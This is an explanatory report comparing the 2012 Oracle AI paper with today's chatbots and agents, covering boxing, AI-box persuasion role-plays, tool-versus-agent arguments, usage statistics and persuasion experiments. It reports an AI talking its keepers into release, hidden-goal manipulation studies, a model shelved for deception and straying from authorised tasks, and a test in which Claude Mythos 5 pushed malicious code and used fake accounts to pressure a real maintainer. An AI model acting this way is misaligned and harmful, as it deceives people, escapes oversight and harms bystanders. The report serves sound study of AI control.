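# The 2012 "Oracle AI" Paper Compared with Chatbots and AI Agents

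## What the 2012 paper proposed and assumed

An Oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. The idea comes from the study of AI safety, where people have proposed it as a way to get useful work from a machine more intelligent than its makers without letting it act for itself. *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), is the main academic treatment of the idea. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that Bostrom, a philosopher, founded in 2005 and that closed in 2024. Their peer-reviewed paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*. It analyses a safety proposal and contains no dated forecast, so readers have to infer the authors' expectations from their assumptions and recommendations.

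*Thinking inside the box* addresses the danger of a superintelligent system with flawed goals. Armstrong and colleagues see no strong reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines. A system far above that level would have great power to direct the future, and it would use that power to pursue whatever goals its designers had managed to give it, including any mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a typical example in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Designers reward an AI for human smiles, reasoning that happy people smile, and a powerful enough AI finds that it can get more smiles by surgery on people's faces. According to the abstract, solving the problem in general had proved considerably harder than expected, so the paper considers a narrower case, in which the AI does nothing except answer questions.

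The oracle was already an old suggestion by then. The encyclopaedia on LessWrong, a discussion site, credits the name to Bostrom and calls the oracle a "regularly proposed solution". Its supporters often argued that a machine which only answers questions would need no goals. Yudkowsky disagreed, because such a machine has to decide what information to gather, which methods to try, and which of an enormous number of possible answers to give. Whatever steers those choices towards good answers works as a goal, and a goal leads to subgoals. The LessWrong entry adds that an oracle might work out that it could answer more accurately if it turned all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. Most of the 2012 paper is about whether the restraints on such a powerful system would hold.

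### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom compared the oracle with two other types of system, which he called the genie and the sovereign. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues an open-ended mandate on its own.

Suppose a health ministry wants to end an outbreak of malaria. An oracle would explain in writing which measures should work in which districts, and officials would judge its advice and do the work themselves. A genie would take the command "end the outbreak", order the bed nets, hire the spraying crews, and stop when the outbreak was over. A sovereign with a standing mandate to protect public health might not need a request. It could begin before the ministry had noticed the outbreak and keep working after it ended, for example by draining the marshes.

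Oracles and genies are less distinct than the example suggests. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a subtype of genies, and a genie whose only commands are questions behaves like an oracle. An oracle could also answer a question with step-by-step instructions for doing what a genie would have done, or with a genie's source code.

### The assumed machine and its safeguards

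Armstrong and colleagues assumed a simple design for the oracle so that they had something specific to reason about. The oracle runs on a single confined machine, and its keepers can easily shut it down or reset it. Its knowledge of the world sits in a separate read-only store that the keepers can detach.

With these features, the keepers have only one site to guard and no copies to track down. A reset erases whatever the system has worked out about its questioners, so it cannot develop a scheme from one conversation to the next. Because the store is detachable, the keepers can also control how much the system knows about the world while it works on a problem.

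The authors assumed intelligence at or above the human level, and much of their argument depends on this. The dangers they describe come from a system that can model its keepers and think of moves they have not foreseen. A pocket calculator also only answers questions, but it needs no guarding because it can do neither. Good behaviour in a much weaker system is therefore poor evidence against the paper's warnings. Bad behaviour in a weaker system is more informative, because the authors expected the problems to grow with ability.

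"Thinking Inside the Box" groups the safeguards into three types. Capability control limits what the AI can do, chiefly by boxing, which means confining it physically and restricting the information that goes in and out. Motivational control shapes the AI's goals, for instance by making it indifferent to being shut down. Checks and balances divide control among several parties, such as AIs that constrain one another, so that safety does not depend on a single system.

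Motivational control is hard even if the designers give an oracle the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky worked through this suggestion in 2008. Suppose the designers attach an infinite penalty to every other effect. The AI is a physical object, so current flows through its circuits, its disk spins, and its moving parts exert a minute gravitational pull on things outside the room. Every course of action then carries the same infinite penalty, and the goal gives the AI no reason to choose one over another. The designers have to specify which effects count, which is a large part of the problem they were hoping to avoid. Yudkowsky did not think an oracle was impossible to build, but he objected to people treating the phrase "only answers questions" as a specification.

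### The AI-box role-plays

An AI sealed in a box still has to communicate with somebody, and that person could let it out. People who favoured boxing tended to answer that the person could always say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this by role-play. He played the AI, and the gatekeeper was a volunteer who could not imagine what an AI might say to change his mind. The two talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky paid the gatekeeper if he held out. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let the AI out.

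Those two games had no agreed rules beyond the minimum time and a promise of secrecy. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller protocol, which he says he had followed from the start. Under it, the AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI; tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic and flat refusal, as long as he keeps talking.

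Yudkowsky reported three further games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. He thought these gatekeepers were more curious than convinced that an AI could not persuade them, but the money tempted him. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. In total, gatekeepers released the AI in three of the five games.

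Armstrong and colleagues cite the role-plays as a reason to take social engineering seriously, meaning an AI's use of persuasion or deception to get people to do something. If one man typing at a keyboard can persuade people who had resolved to refuse, a superhuman intelligence should be able to do it too. A human player's defeats offer little reassurance, since the AI might succeed where he failed.

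This evidence is very informal. Yudkowsky was the persuader in all five games, no outsider has seen what the players said, and gatekeepers who gave in did not release a real AI. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that some people who feel certain they will refuse are wrong, but not how often trained operators would give in to a real AI.

### What the authors concluded

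Armstrong and colleagues introduce the oracle as "one common suggestion" for making advanced AI safe. They call their review of the safeguards "generally discouraging" because no method they examined was enough to make an oracle safe. They still judged oracles safer than unrestricted AI, mainly because confinement makes more safeguards available and strengthens some of the others, and they thought the approach deserved further research. In the abstract, they write that this limited form of AI "might be safer" but "still remains potentially dangerous". Being safer than an AI that is free to act is a low standard, and they do not claim that oracles meet a higher one. LessWrong's entry likewise refers to a "cautious conclusion".

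The paper supports the claim that an oracle would be "comparatively safer". Some readers also take it to say that advanced AI would naturally take the form of an oracle, but the text gives little support for this. People worried about safety often propose oracles, which tells us little about what engineers will want to build.

Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) also counts against the bolder reading. It responded to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had argued for "tool AI". Karnofsky's tool would calculate the best action and display it for a person to consider, whereas an agent would carry it out. Armstrong doubted that this would make AI much safer. He argued that a superintelligence's plans would be too long and technical for people to judge directly, so they would depend on the AI's own summaries. A plan that people abandon halfway also achieves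 nothing, so a search for effective plans would favour those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

He then asked whether anyone was likely to build a superintelligent tool. He wrote that tools work very well for finding a route between towns, but that "an agent AI is much more useful" for complex plans that involve research and experiments. He ended by calling the oracle a "more sensible" approach to look into. He probably would not have put it that way if he thought AI was heading towards oracles anyway. His recommendation does assume that builders could limit a system to answering questions if they chose to, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they would.

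### Bostrom's restatement in 2014

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for an online reading group, Bostrom held that oracles, genies and sovereigns could more or less imitate one another, and so differ little in what they could ultimately bring about. They differ mainly in how their makers could control them. Boxing suits an oracle, but it suits a genie much less well and cannot work for a sovereign, whose purpose is to operate in the world.

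An oracle's goal could also be simpler. An AI that tries to maximise its accuracy over all future questions has a reason to manipulate people into asking easy ones. Bostrom's remedy was to load a single question, let the program answer it and terminate, and reset the machine before loading another. He also suggested running several oracles that cannot communicate and showing people only the answers that all the oracles agree on. Because an answer can deviate from the truth in many ways, oracles that cannot coordinate might not settle on the same false one. Even an oracle that nobody trusted could be useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs.

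Bostrom thought safety depended on more than control, which alone would rank the oracle safest and the sovereign least safe. An oracle gives great power to whoever asks it questions, and that person may be corrupt or unwise. Designers could in principle build a sovereign that favours nobody and resists capture. He concluded that the ranking was not easy to determine, a more guarded position than the one in the paper he had co-written two years before.

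Bostrom was sceptical of tool AI. He thought ordinary software is harmless largely because it is weak, whereas a tool that could replace a superintelligence would have to run an extremely powerful search for solutions. The search might find a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, and a user who followed the plan would cause the harm himself. The search might also begin to plan how to do its own work, and that plan could start with acquiring more computers or getting rid of people who might interrupt. If agent-like behaviour can emerge unplanned, Bostrom argued, it may be better to build an agent deliberately and keep its goals where programmers can inspect them.

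### Chatbots and agents

The systems this report compares with the 2012 proposal came later. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model with further training that makes it reply usefully in conversation. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. A surrounding program reads the model's output, performs the action it specifies, such as running code or sending a message, and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the task ends. The same model can serve as a chatbot in one product and as an agent in another.

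Judged only by its output, a chatbot looks like an oracle and an agent like a genie. Quillette (2024), in a retrospective on Bostrom's book, used this distinction to classify ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can adapt and connect to other services, as genies. The 2012 analysis also depended on the conditions around the system, which the table lists.

| Matter | What the 2012 paper assumed or advised | What to look for in systems since 2022 |
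|---|---|---|
| Confinement | One isolated machine that keepers can shut down or reset, with a detachable read-only store of knowledge | Where the models run and what they can reach |
| Incentives | Builders have safety reasons to keep the AI to answering, while competition pulls the other way | What developers and customers gain when a model acts |
| Users | A limited group of people who know the danger and follow rules | Who talks to the models, and how they prepare |
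| Questions | Questioners choose with care, since some answers are dangerous to receive or to follow | What people ask, and what the models refuse |
| Training | Rewards can shape an AI's motives, but may teach it something other than the intended goal | How developers train models, and what the models learn |
| Checking | Test questions with known answers help, but say less about answers that nobody can verify | How developers test models, and whether the models recognise the tests |

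## From answering questions to taking actions

Armstrong and colleagues thought physically isolating the machine would be "reasonably easy". Its keepers would lock it away, give it no robotic arms or other manipulators, and supply its knowledge through the detachable read-only store. The researchers worried more about the machine's answers, because a person reading them might act on them.

By itself, a language model can also act only through its readers, because it produces only text. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first tools, it explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that a model alone can only "emit text", and that "another process" must follow any instructions in the text. This process is an ordinary computer program, and it can be simple.

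### How text becomes action

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, connected GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, to a simple text-only web browser to improve its answers to open-ended questions, such as how to train the local crows to bring gifts.

The surrounding program first gives the model a written summary containing the question, any passages the model has already saved, a list of past actions, the visible part of the current web page, and the number of actions left. As always, the model writes more text, such as the line "Search how to train crows to bring you gifts". The program recognises the word "Search" as a command, sends the rest of the line to Microsoft's Bing search engine, and puts the results into a new summary. The model reads that and writes another line, perhaps a command to open a page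 called "Gifts From Crows". In Nakano and colleagues' example, the list of past actions shows a search, a click, a saved quotation and a return to the results, with 96 actions left.

The loop continues until the model writes a command to stop or runs out of actions. The program then gives the model the question and the saved quotations, and the model writes an answer. Between steps, the model retains only what is in the summary. If it writes anything other than a listed command, the program ignores it but still counts it as an action.

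The same procedure can carry out harmful commands as well as harmless ones. If a programmer adds "send this email" to the list, the system can send email with the same model and the same loop. The limits on what an agent can do therefore depend largely on the surrounding program, which determines the commands it will carry out and the accounts and machines it can use. The box in the 2012 paper was a machine's physical isolation, while an agent's box is a set of permissions that a developer or customer can change in minutes.

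WebGPT's purpose was still to answer questions, like an oracle's, but it took actions to do so, and these seem to have helped. People preferred the best model's answers to those of the humans who had shown it how to use the browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. In the 2012 paper, humans would have chosen the oracle's reading material in advance, whereas WebGPT found its own online. OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the project that this brought new risks. The model could only send searches and follow existing links, but even those actions can have side effects. OpenAI judged GPT-3 nowhere near capable enough to exploit those side effects dangerously, and added that the risk would grow with capability.

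### Wider access, 2021 to 2026

The public met language models in a more oracle-like form. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and soon grew at a record pace, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). OpenAI (2022) presented it as a conversational model that could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, and described no tools. But it was much less confined than the paper's boxed oracle, because it ran in data centres and strangers could use it free over the internet. Some other developers have since published their models for download, so there is no single site to guard and nobody can track down every copy.

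On 23 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI began giving a small group of users plugins that let it call on outside services such as the travel company Expedia and the grocery service Instacart. OpenAI's own browser plugin could retrieve pages but not submit forms. Its code plugin ran programs in a sealed environment without internet access. OpenAI admitted that this made the code tool less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff". Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get round safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore knew the dangers of connecting ChatGPT to outside services and kept some of the confinement proposed for an Oracle AI, but it described those limits as a starting point.

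In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. A program sends the model screenshots, and the model replies with mouse movements and keystrokes. Because the model could use software made for people, it no longer needed a special connection to each service. Coding agents followed in 2025. OpenAI released Codex in April, at first only for use in a terminal, and Anthropic released Claude Code the same year. These agents read a user's files, write and run programs, look at the errors and try again. By 2026 people were also using them to draft documents and analyse data.

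A July 2026 incident shows how internet access can let a model affect people outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyber misuse were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, which published its investigation that October, says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

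When the institute replayed the scenario, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the same model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less. One incident with safeguards deliberately off cannot show how often agents in ordinary use do anything similar, but it is relevant to the value of a box. On a machine with no outside connection, the same behaviour would have produced a worrying log file without involving a stranger.

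The 2012 analysis also hardly considered victims like the maintainer, who had asked the model nothing and had no reason to expect to be targeted. Armstrong and colleagues feared that an oracle would manipulate the people questioning it, who at least know they are dealing with an AI and can prepare.

### The dispute over tools and agents

In 2012, people still debated whether developers would want to build agents at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as his example of tool AI. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. He argued that as long as programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step.

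Nearly all the software Karnofsky knew of could run as a tool, so he thought the tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI. He also objected that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed an "agent trapped in a box", with drives that its keepers must restrain, whereas his tool would have no drives. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

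Yudkowsky replied later that year that Karnofsky had looked at an unusual kind of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without waiting for approval, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act on their own. People notice the programs that advise them because those are the ones they interact with. He also doubted that displaying a plan was simple. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which no player can read. Somebody therefore has to specify what counts as a good explanation, which raises the problem of flawed goals again.

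The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a more direct prediction in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If human review takes up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human overseers account for half of the delay can therefore at most double its speed. The better the AI becomes, the more human review holds the process back. Gwern pointed to chess teams of humans and computers, in which the human first chose the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 was increasingly the one whose mistakes lost games.

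Gwern also argued that being able to act should make a system more intelligent. It can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source, so it should also become better at answering questions. An agent can always decline to act and so do as well as a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting is a bad idea. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to persist.

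*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to judge the dispute four months after ChatGPT appeared. JP Addison was tempted to "call it a wash". He thought a single system had become useful for far more things than the tool camp had expected but, to his surprise, had remained "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought it already clear that development was heading towards agents by default. He said he would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without human involvement or to learn as they went along, and no coordinated slowdown explained this.

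Addison's description was reasonable in April 2023 but is now out of date. He suspected this might happen, writing that AIs still had plenty of time to become agentic. Kokotajlo's deadline is not until 2028, but he would be wrong only if all of his conditions held, and agents already take long series of actions by themselves.

Karnofsky was partly right. A very general AI could work without carrying out its own plans, as the first ChatGPT did, and planning can be separated from execution. But the default he described, in which AI does not carry out its plans, lasted only a few months. A programmer who can leave out execution can just as easily add it later, and the crow example shows how little work that takes.

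Gwern's economic argument looks strong. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same explanation for why companies have made AIs agentic, which is that "it makes business sense" and users want it. The claim about intelligence is harder to judge. ChatGPT's underlying model acquired most of its broad knowledge by predicting existing text, without taking any actions. But Nakano and colleagues found that every WebGPT model gave a larger share of true answers than every GPT-3 model on questions that invite common misconceptions. WebGPT had extra training from human ratings as well as a browser, so the browser may not explain all of the difference.

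### How much people use agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of Codex with the use of ChatGPT. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as contractors. They had the company's usage records for people with personal accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI's own staff, and used automated classifiers to sort requests without reading the messages. They measured use partly in output tokens, the word fragments a model generates. The figures below cover the four weeks to 11 June 2026.

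| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The columns differ so much because an agent produces far more text per request than a chatbot does. Suppose 99 people each get a 500-token answer to a question, while one person gives an agent a job that takes 50,000 tokens of code, commands and intermediate notes. The agent accounts for 1% of the requests but just over half of the tokens. Heavy users widen the gap. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's, because many engineers did not use it.

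The product names are also an imperfect guide to who is using an agent. In the week before 11 June, ChatGPT used at least one tool in 21.9% of its turns, and Codex in 60.3%, so a good deal of ChatGPT use involves some action and many exchanges with Codex are plain conversation. OpenAI's staff are also a special case because they have unlimited use of the models and their employer encouraged them to adopt Codex. The evidence suggests that most individuals still use OpenAI's models much like an oracle, while agents account for most of the work by volume in organisations that have adopted them.

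People also gave agents larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These estimates don't show whether the agent completed the task. At OpenAI, 28.6% of Codex users ran five or more agents at once at some point in a single week. Nobody can read every step of five agents' work as it happens, so people have to check much of it afterwards, and some may never be checked.

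The product seems to affect how much people delegate. In its Economic Index of June 2026, Anthropic used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in ordinary chat and in Cowork, the company's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

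Claude Code sessions ran on Anthropic's most capable models more often, but that does not account for the gap. Among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. These differences are modest on a five-point scale, and they may arise because people who want to delegate choose Claude Code. Grouping Cowork with chat probably makes the difference look smaller than it would be for chat alone. Even so, the same model works more like an oracle in one product and more like a genie in another, which complicates any safety argument that treats "oracle" as a kind of machine.

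### Racing and restraint

Armstrong and colleagues worried that if several groups race to build advanced AI, those that cut corners on safety gain an advantage, and a carefully confined oracle is a slow way to compete. The history of tool use partly fits this concern. Developers loosened the confinement in stages over about four years, and each stage made the product more useful. Karnofsky had imagined that whoever did this would be defying conventional wisdom. But OpenAI did it publicly, with safety testing, and at the start it could reasonably say that the models were too weak to do much damage. By the time the models had become far more capable, customers depended on their connections to outside tools.

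Two decisions in late 2026 point the other way. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, and the *Journal* reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

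A company that always cut corners would have done neither, so the strongest form of the prediction, that competition leaves no room for caution, is false. The two decisions don't refute the weaker form, though. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers did not wait long. A model that deceives people and strays from its task is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to be cautious. Anthropic's decision looks like a bigger sacrifice, but smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which the AI Futures Project estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It is also too early to know whether Anthropic will lose ground to a rival because of the decision.

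## Who asks the questions, and what they ask

Armstrong and colleagues wanted to restrict an oracle's users as well as the oracle itself. They recommended a small, guarded project whose staff understood the dangers. The staff would publish their questions in advance, and perhaps ask only those that 90% of voters had approved. Publishing the questions would make it harder to slip in one meant for private gain, such as how to corner the wheat market. The 90% threshold would also block most questions that help one large group at another's expense.

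The authors preferred narrow questions with answers that people could check, and solutions that they could reverse. They advised against long, open-ended conversations, which give an oracle more chances to learn about a person and influence them. The staff would reset the oracle after each answer.

### Predictions and problems

The paper divides questions into predictions, about what would happen in some situation, and problems, about how to achieve something. Its example is a bulldozer. An engineer who asks how far a given bulldozer will sink into wet clay wants a prediction. She supplied the design herself and can check the answer with a field test. If she asks for a better bulldozer, she is setting a problem. The oracle then chooses every part, and she may not understand why.

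Asking an oracle to solve a problem also implicitly asks it to predict whether people will carry out the solution. A design that no company will build achieves nothing, so an oracle looking for a successful design has a reason to consider what would persuade people to build it. "Thinking Inside the Box" suggests using two oracles, one to propose solutions and another to assess them, so that the system that came up with a plan has no part in persuading people to adopt it.

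Asking for a bulldozer is a modest request, because even if the machine causes problems, its effects are local and the owner can scrap it. A plan for a whole economy is much harder to test or undo.

### Limiting the length of answers

The paper also considers output throttling, which limits how much information an oracle can give people. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, so an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "unknown" gives at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, per answer.

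A chatbot's reply might run to 500 tokens. If the model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the reply carries at most 500 × log₂(100,000), or about 8,300 bits, which is equivalent to about 5,200 three-way answers. The true figure is far lower, because most strings of tokens are gibberish and readers can guess many of the words in a sensible sentence. But even at one bit per token, the reply would carry as much information as about 315 three-way answers.

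Throttling leaves an oracle little room for a hidden computer program or a long persuasive speech. But as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, the oracle can still influence people through what its answer says. If a general asks whether the enemy is about to attack, a false "yes" could start a war.

### A billion questioners

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September 2026. These users do not publish their questions or put them to a vote, and they can start a conversation with no question in mind and keep it going for hours.

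Chatbots roughly follow the paper's rule about resetting the machine, because a language model does not normally change as people talk to it and each new conversation starts from the same point. Developers have partly undone this with features such as ChatGPT's memory, which saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input in later ones. At the September event OpenAI also introduced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities", which would be hard to do without some record of past work.

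Developers screen questions automatically, and only after someone has asked them. They train models to refuse certain requests and use filters to look for misuse. These measures mostly protect other people from the questioner, while the 2012 paper's rules were also meant to protect the questioner from the oracle.

### What people ask ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) examined messages from individual accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The team included OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the whole sample at 1.5 million conversations. A model classified the messages so that no researcher had to read them. It labelled 49% as asking (the user wanted information or advice), 40% as doing (the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task) and 11% as expressing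 (the user shared a thought or feeling but wanted neither an answer nor a task done).

"Doing" here mostly means producing text. Writing is by far the most common topic in this category, and more than half of all writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text that the user supplies. An oracle could do all of this without acting on anything outside the conversation.

By the paper's standards, many of these users are setting problems. Practical guidance, including tutoring, how-to advice and health, was the largest group of topics, at 28.3% of messages. Most of these questions are minor, and a bad recipe or study plan is easy to abandon. The users who depart furthest from the rules are those who ask about things they cannot check and those who have no question.

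OpenAI's *From asking to doing*, published in August 2026, reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Asking was still the largest category outside work, so these newer figures do not show a simple move from asking to doing. The data also cover only individual accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates technical and business use.

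For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected data from users instead of relying on the company. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people sought information fell slightly, and the share in which they delegated a task did not grow. Expressive conversations rose from a few per cent of the total to about a fifth or more in every country. Religious questions were common in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection was common in Brazil.

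The participants came from a website for paid online tasks and two thirds were men, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. The researchers also classified whole conversations, while Chatterji and colleagues classified single messages, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Still, expressive use grew within individual users as well as in the totals. Expressive use is the kind of undirected conversation that the 2012 paper advised against.

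### Testing the fear of persuasion

The AI-box role-plays were the main evidence in 2012 that an AI might talk people into things. Researchers have since run large controlled experiments. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

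Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Giving them details about the participant, such as initial view, age and party, added only 0.43 points on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect.

Personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive, which weakens one reason for avoiding long conversations, at least with current models, which seem to persuade mainly by making many claims. But the models in this experiment had only a few facts about each person, while a chatbot with memory may have months of what a user has told it in private.

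*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared models with skilled people. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

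| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points | Lead of unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The last row is a partial test of throttling. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited them to about 55 words and delayed their replies by about a minute and a half, the models lost their advantage but still matched the coached debaters, who were the most persuasive humans in the experiment. Even a 55-word message is very long by the paper's standards. It is roughly 73 tokens, which could carry up to about 1,200 bits by the same calculation as before.

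Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. How strongly they suspected a partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. These results support the paper's preference for checkable questions, though such questions help only if someone checks the answers.

It is less clear how far these results apply to a guard who has resolved not to release an AI. Among people who initially opposed the view they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But they were changing an opinion about public policy, which had no consequences for them. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

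Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, set a harder test than changing opinions by asking participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation averaging seven minutes raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, so studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and getting them to act is easier than getting a reluctant guard to break a rule.

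In all these experiments, people were paid to take part and to give the AI their attention, and the actions they took required little of them. The results show that current models can influence large numbers of people at once, but not that a model can make a particular person do something they have firmly decided against.

### Whose aims does the model pursue?

The models in these experiments were following instructions to persuade. A campaign or a company could give the same instructions and use a model to influence people. Armstrong and colleagues feared a different risk, that an oracle would manipulate people for its own ends.

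Some experiments come closer by hiding the model's goal from the person talking to it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral, and others had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, 28.2% of the people with a neutral adviser switched to the best option, compared with 11.7% of those with a manipulative one.

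*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a hidden objective multiplied the odds of choosing the inferior option by five to eight. If 20% of people would have chosen it anyway, that share would rise to between 56% and 67%. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines how much a model's use of manipulation depends on its instructions. In studies with 10,101 participants, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They told it to use particular manipulative techniques in one version, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether people changed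 their beliefs or behaviour, so a developer who counts such techniques in transcripts may misjudge the harm.

Even here, the researchers supplied the goal. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 is better evidence about a model's own choices. The model had a hacking challenge to complete, and it chose to attempt this by pressing a software maintainer to accept malicious code. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

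The attempt failed because the project did not accept the code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, the model took actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Some of these may not have involved persuasion.

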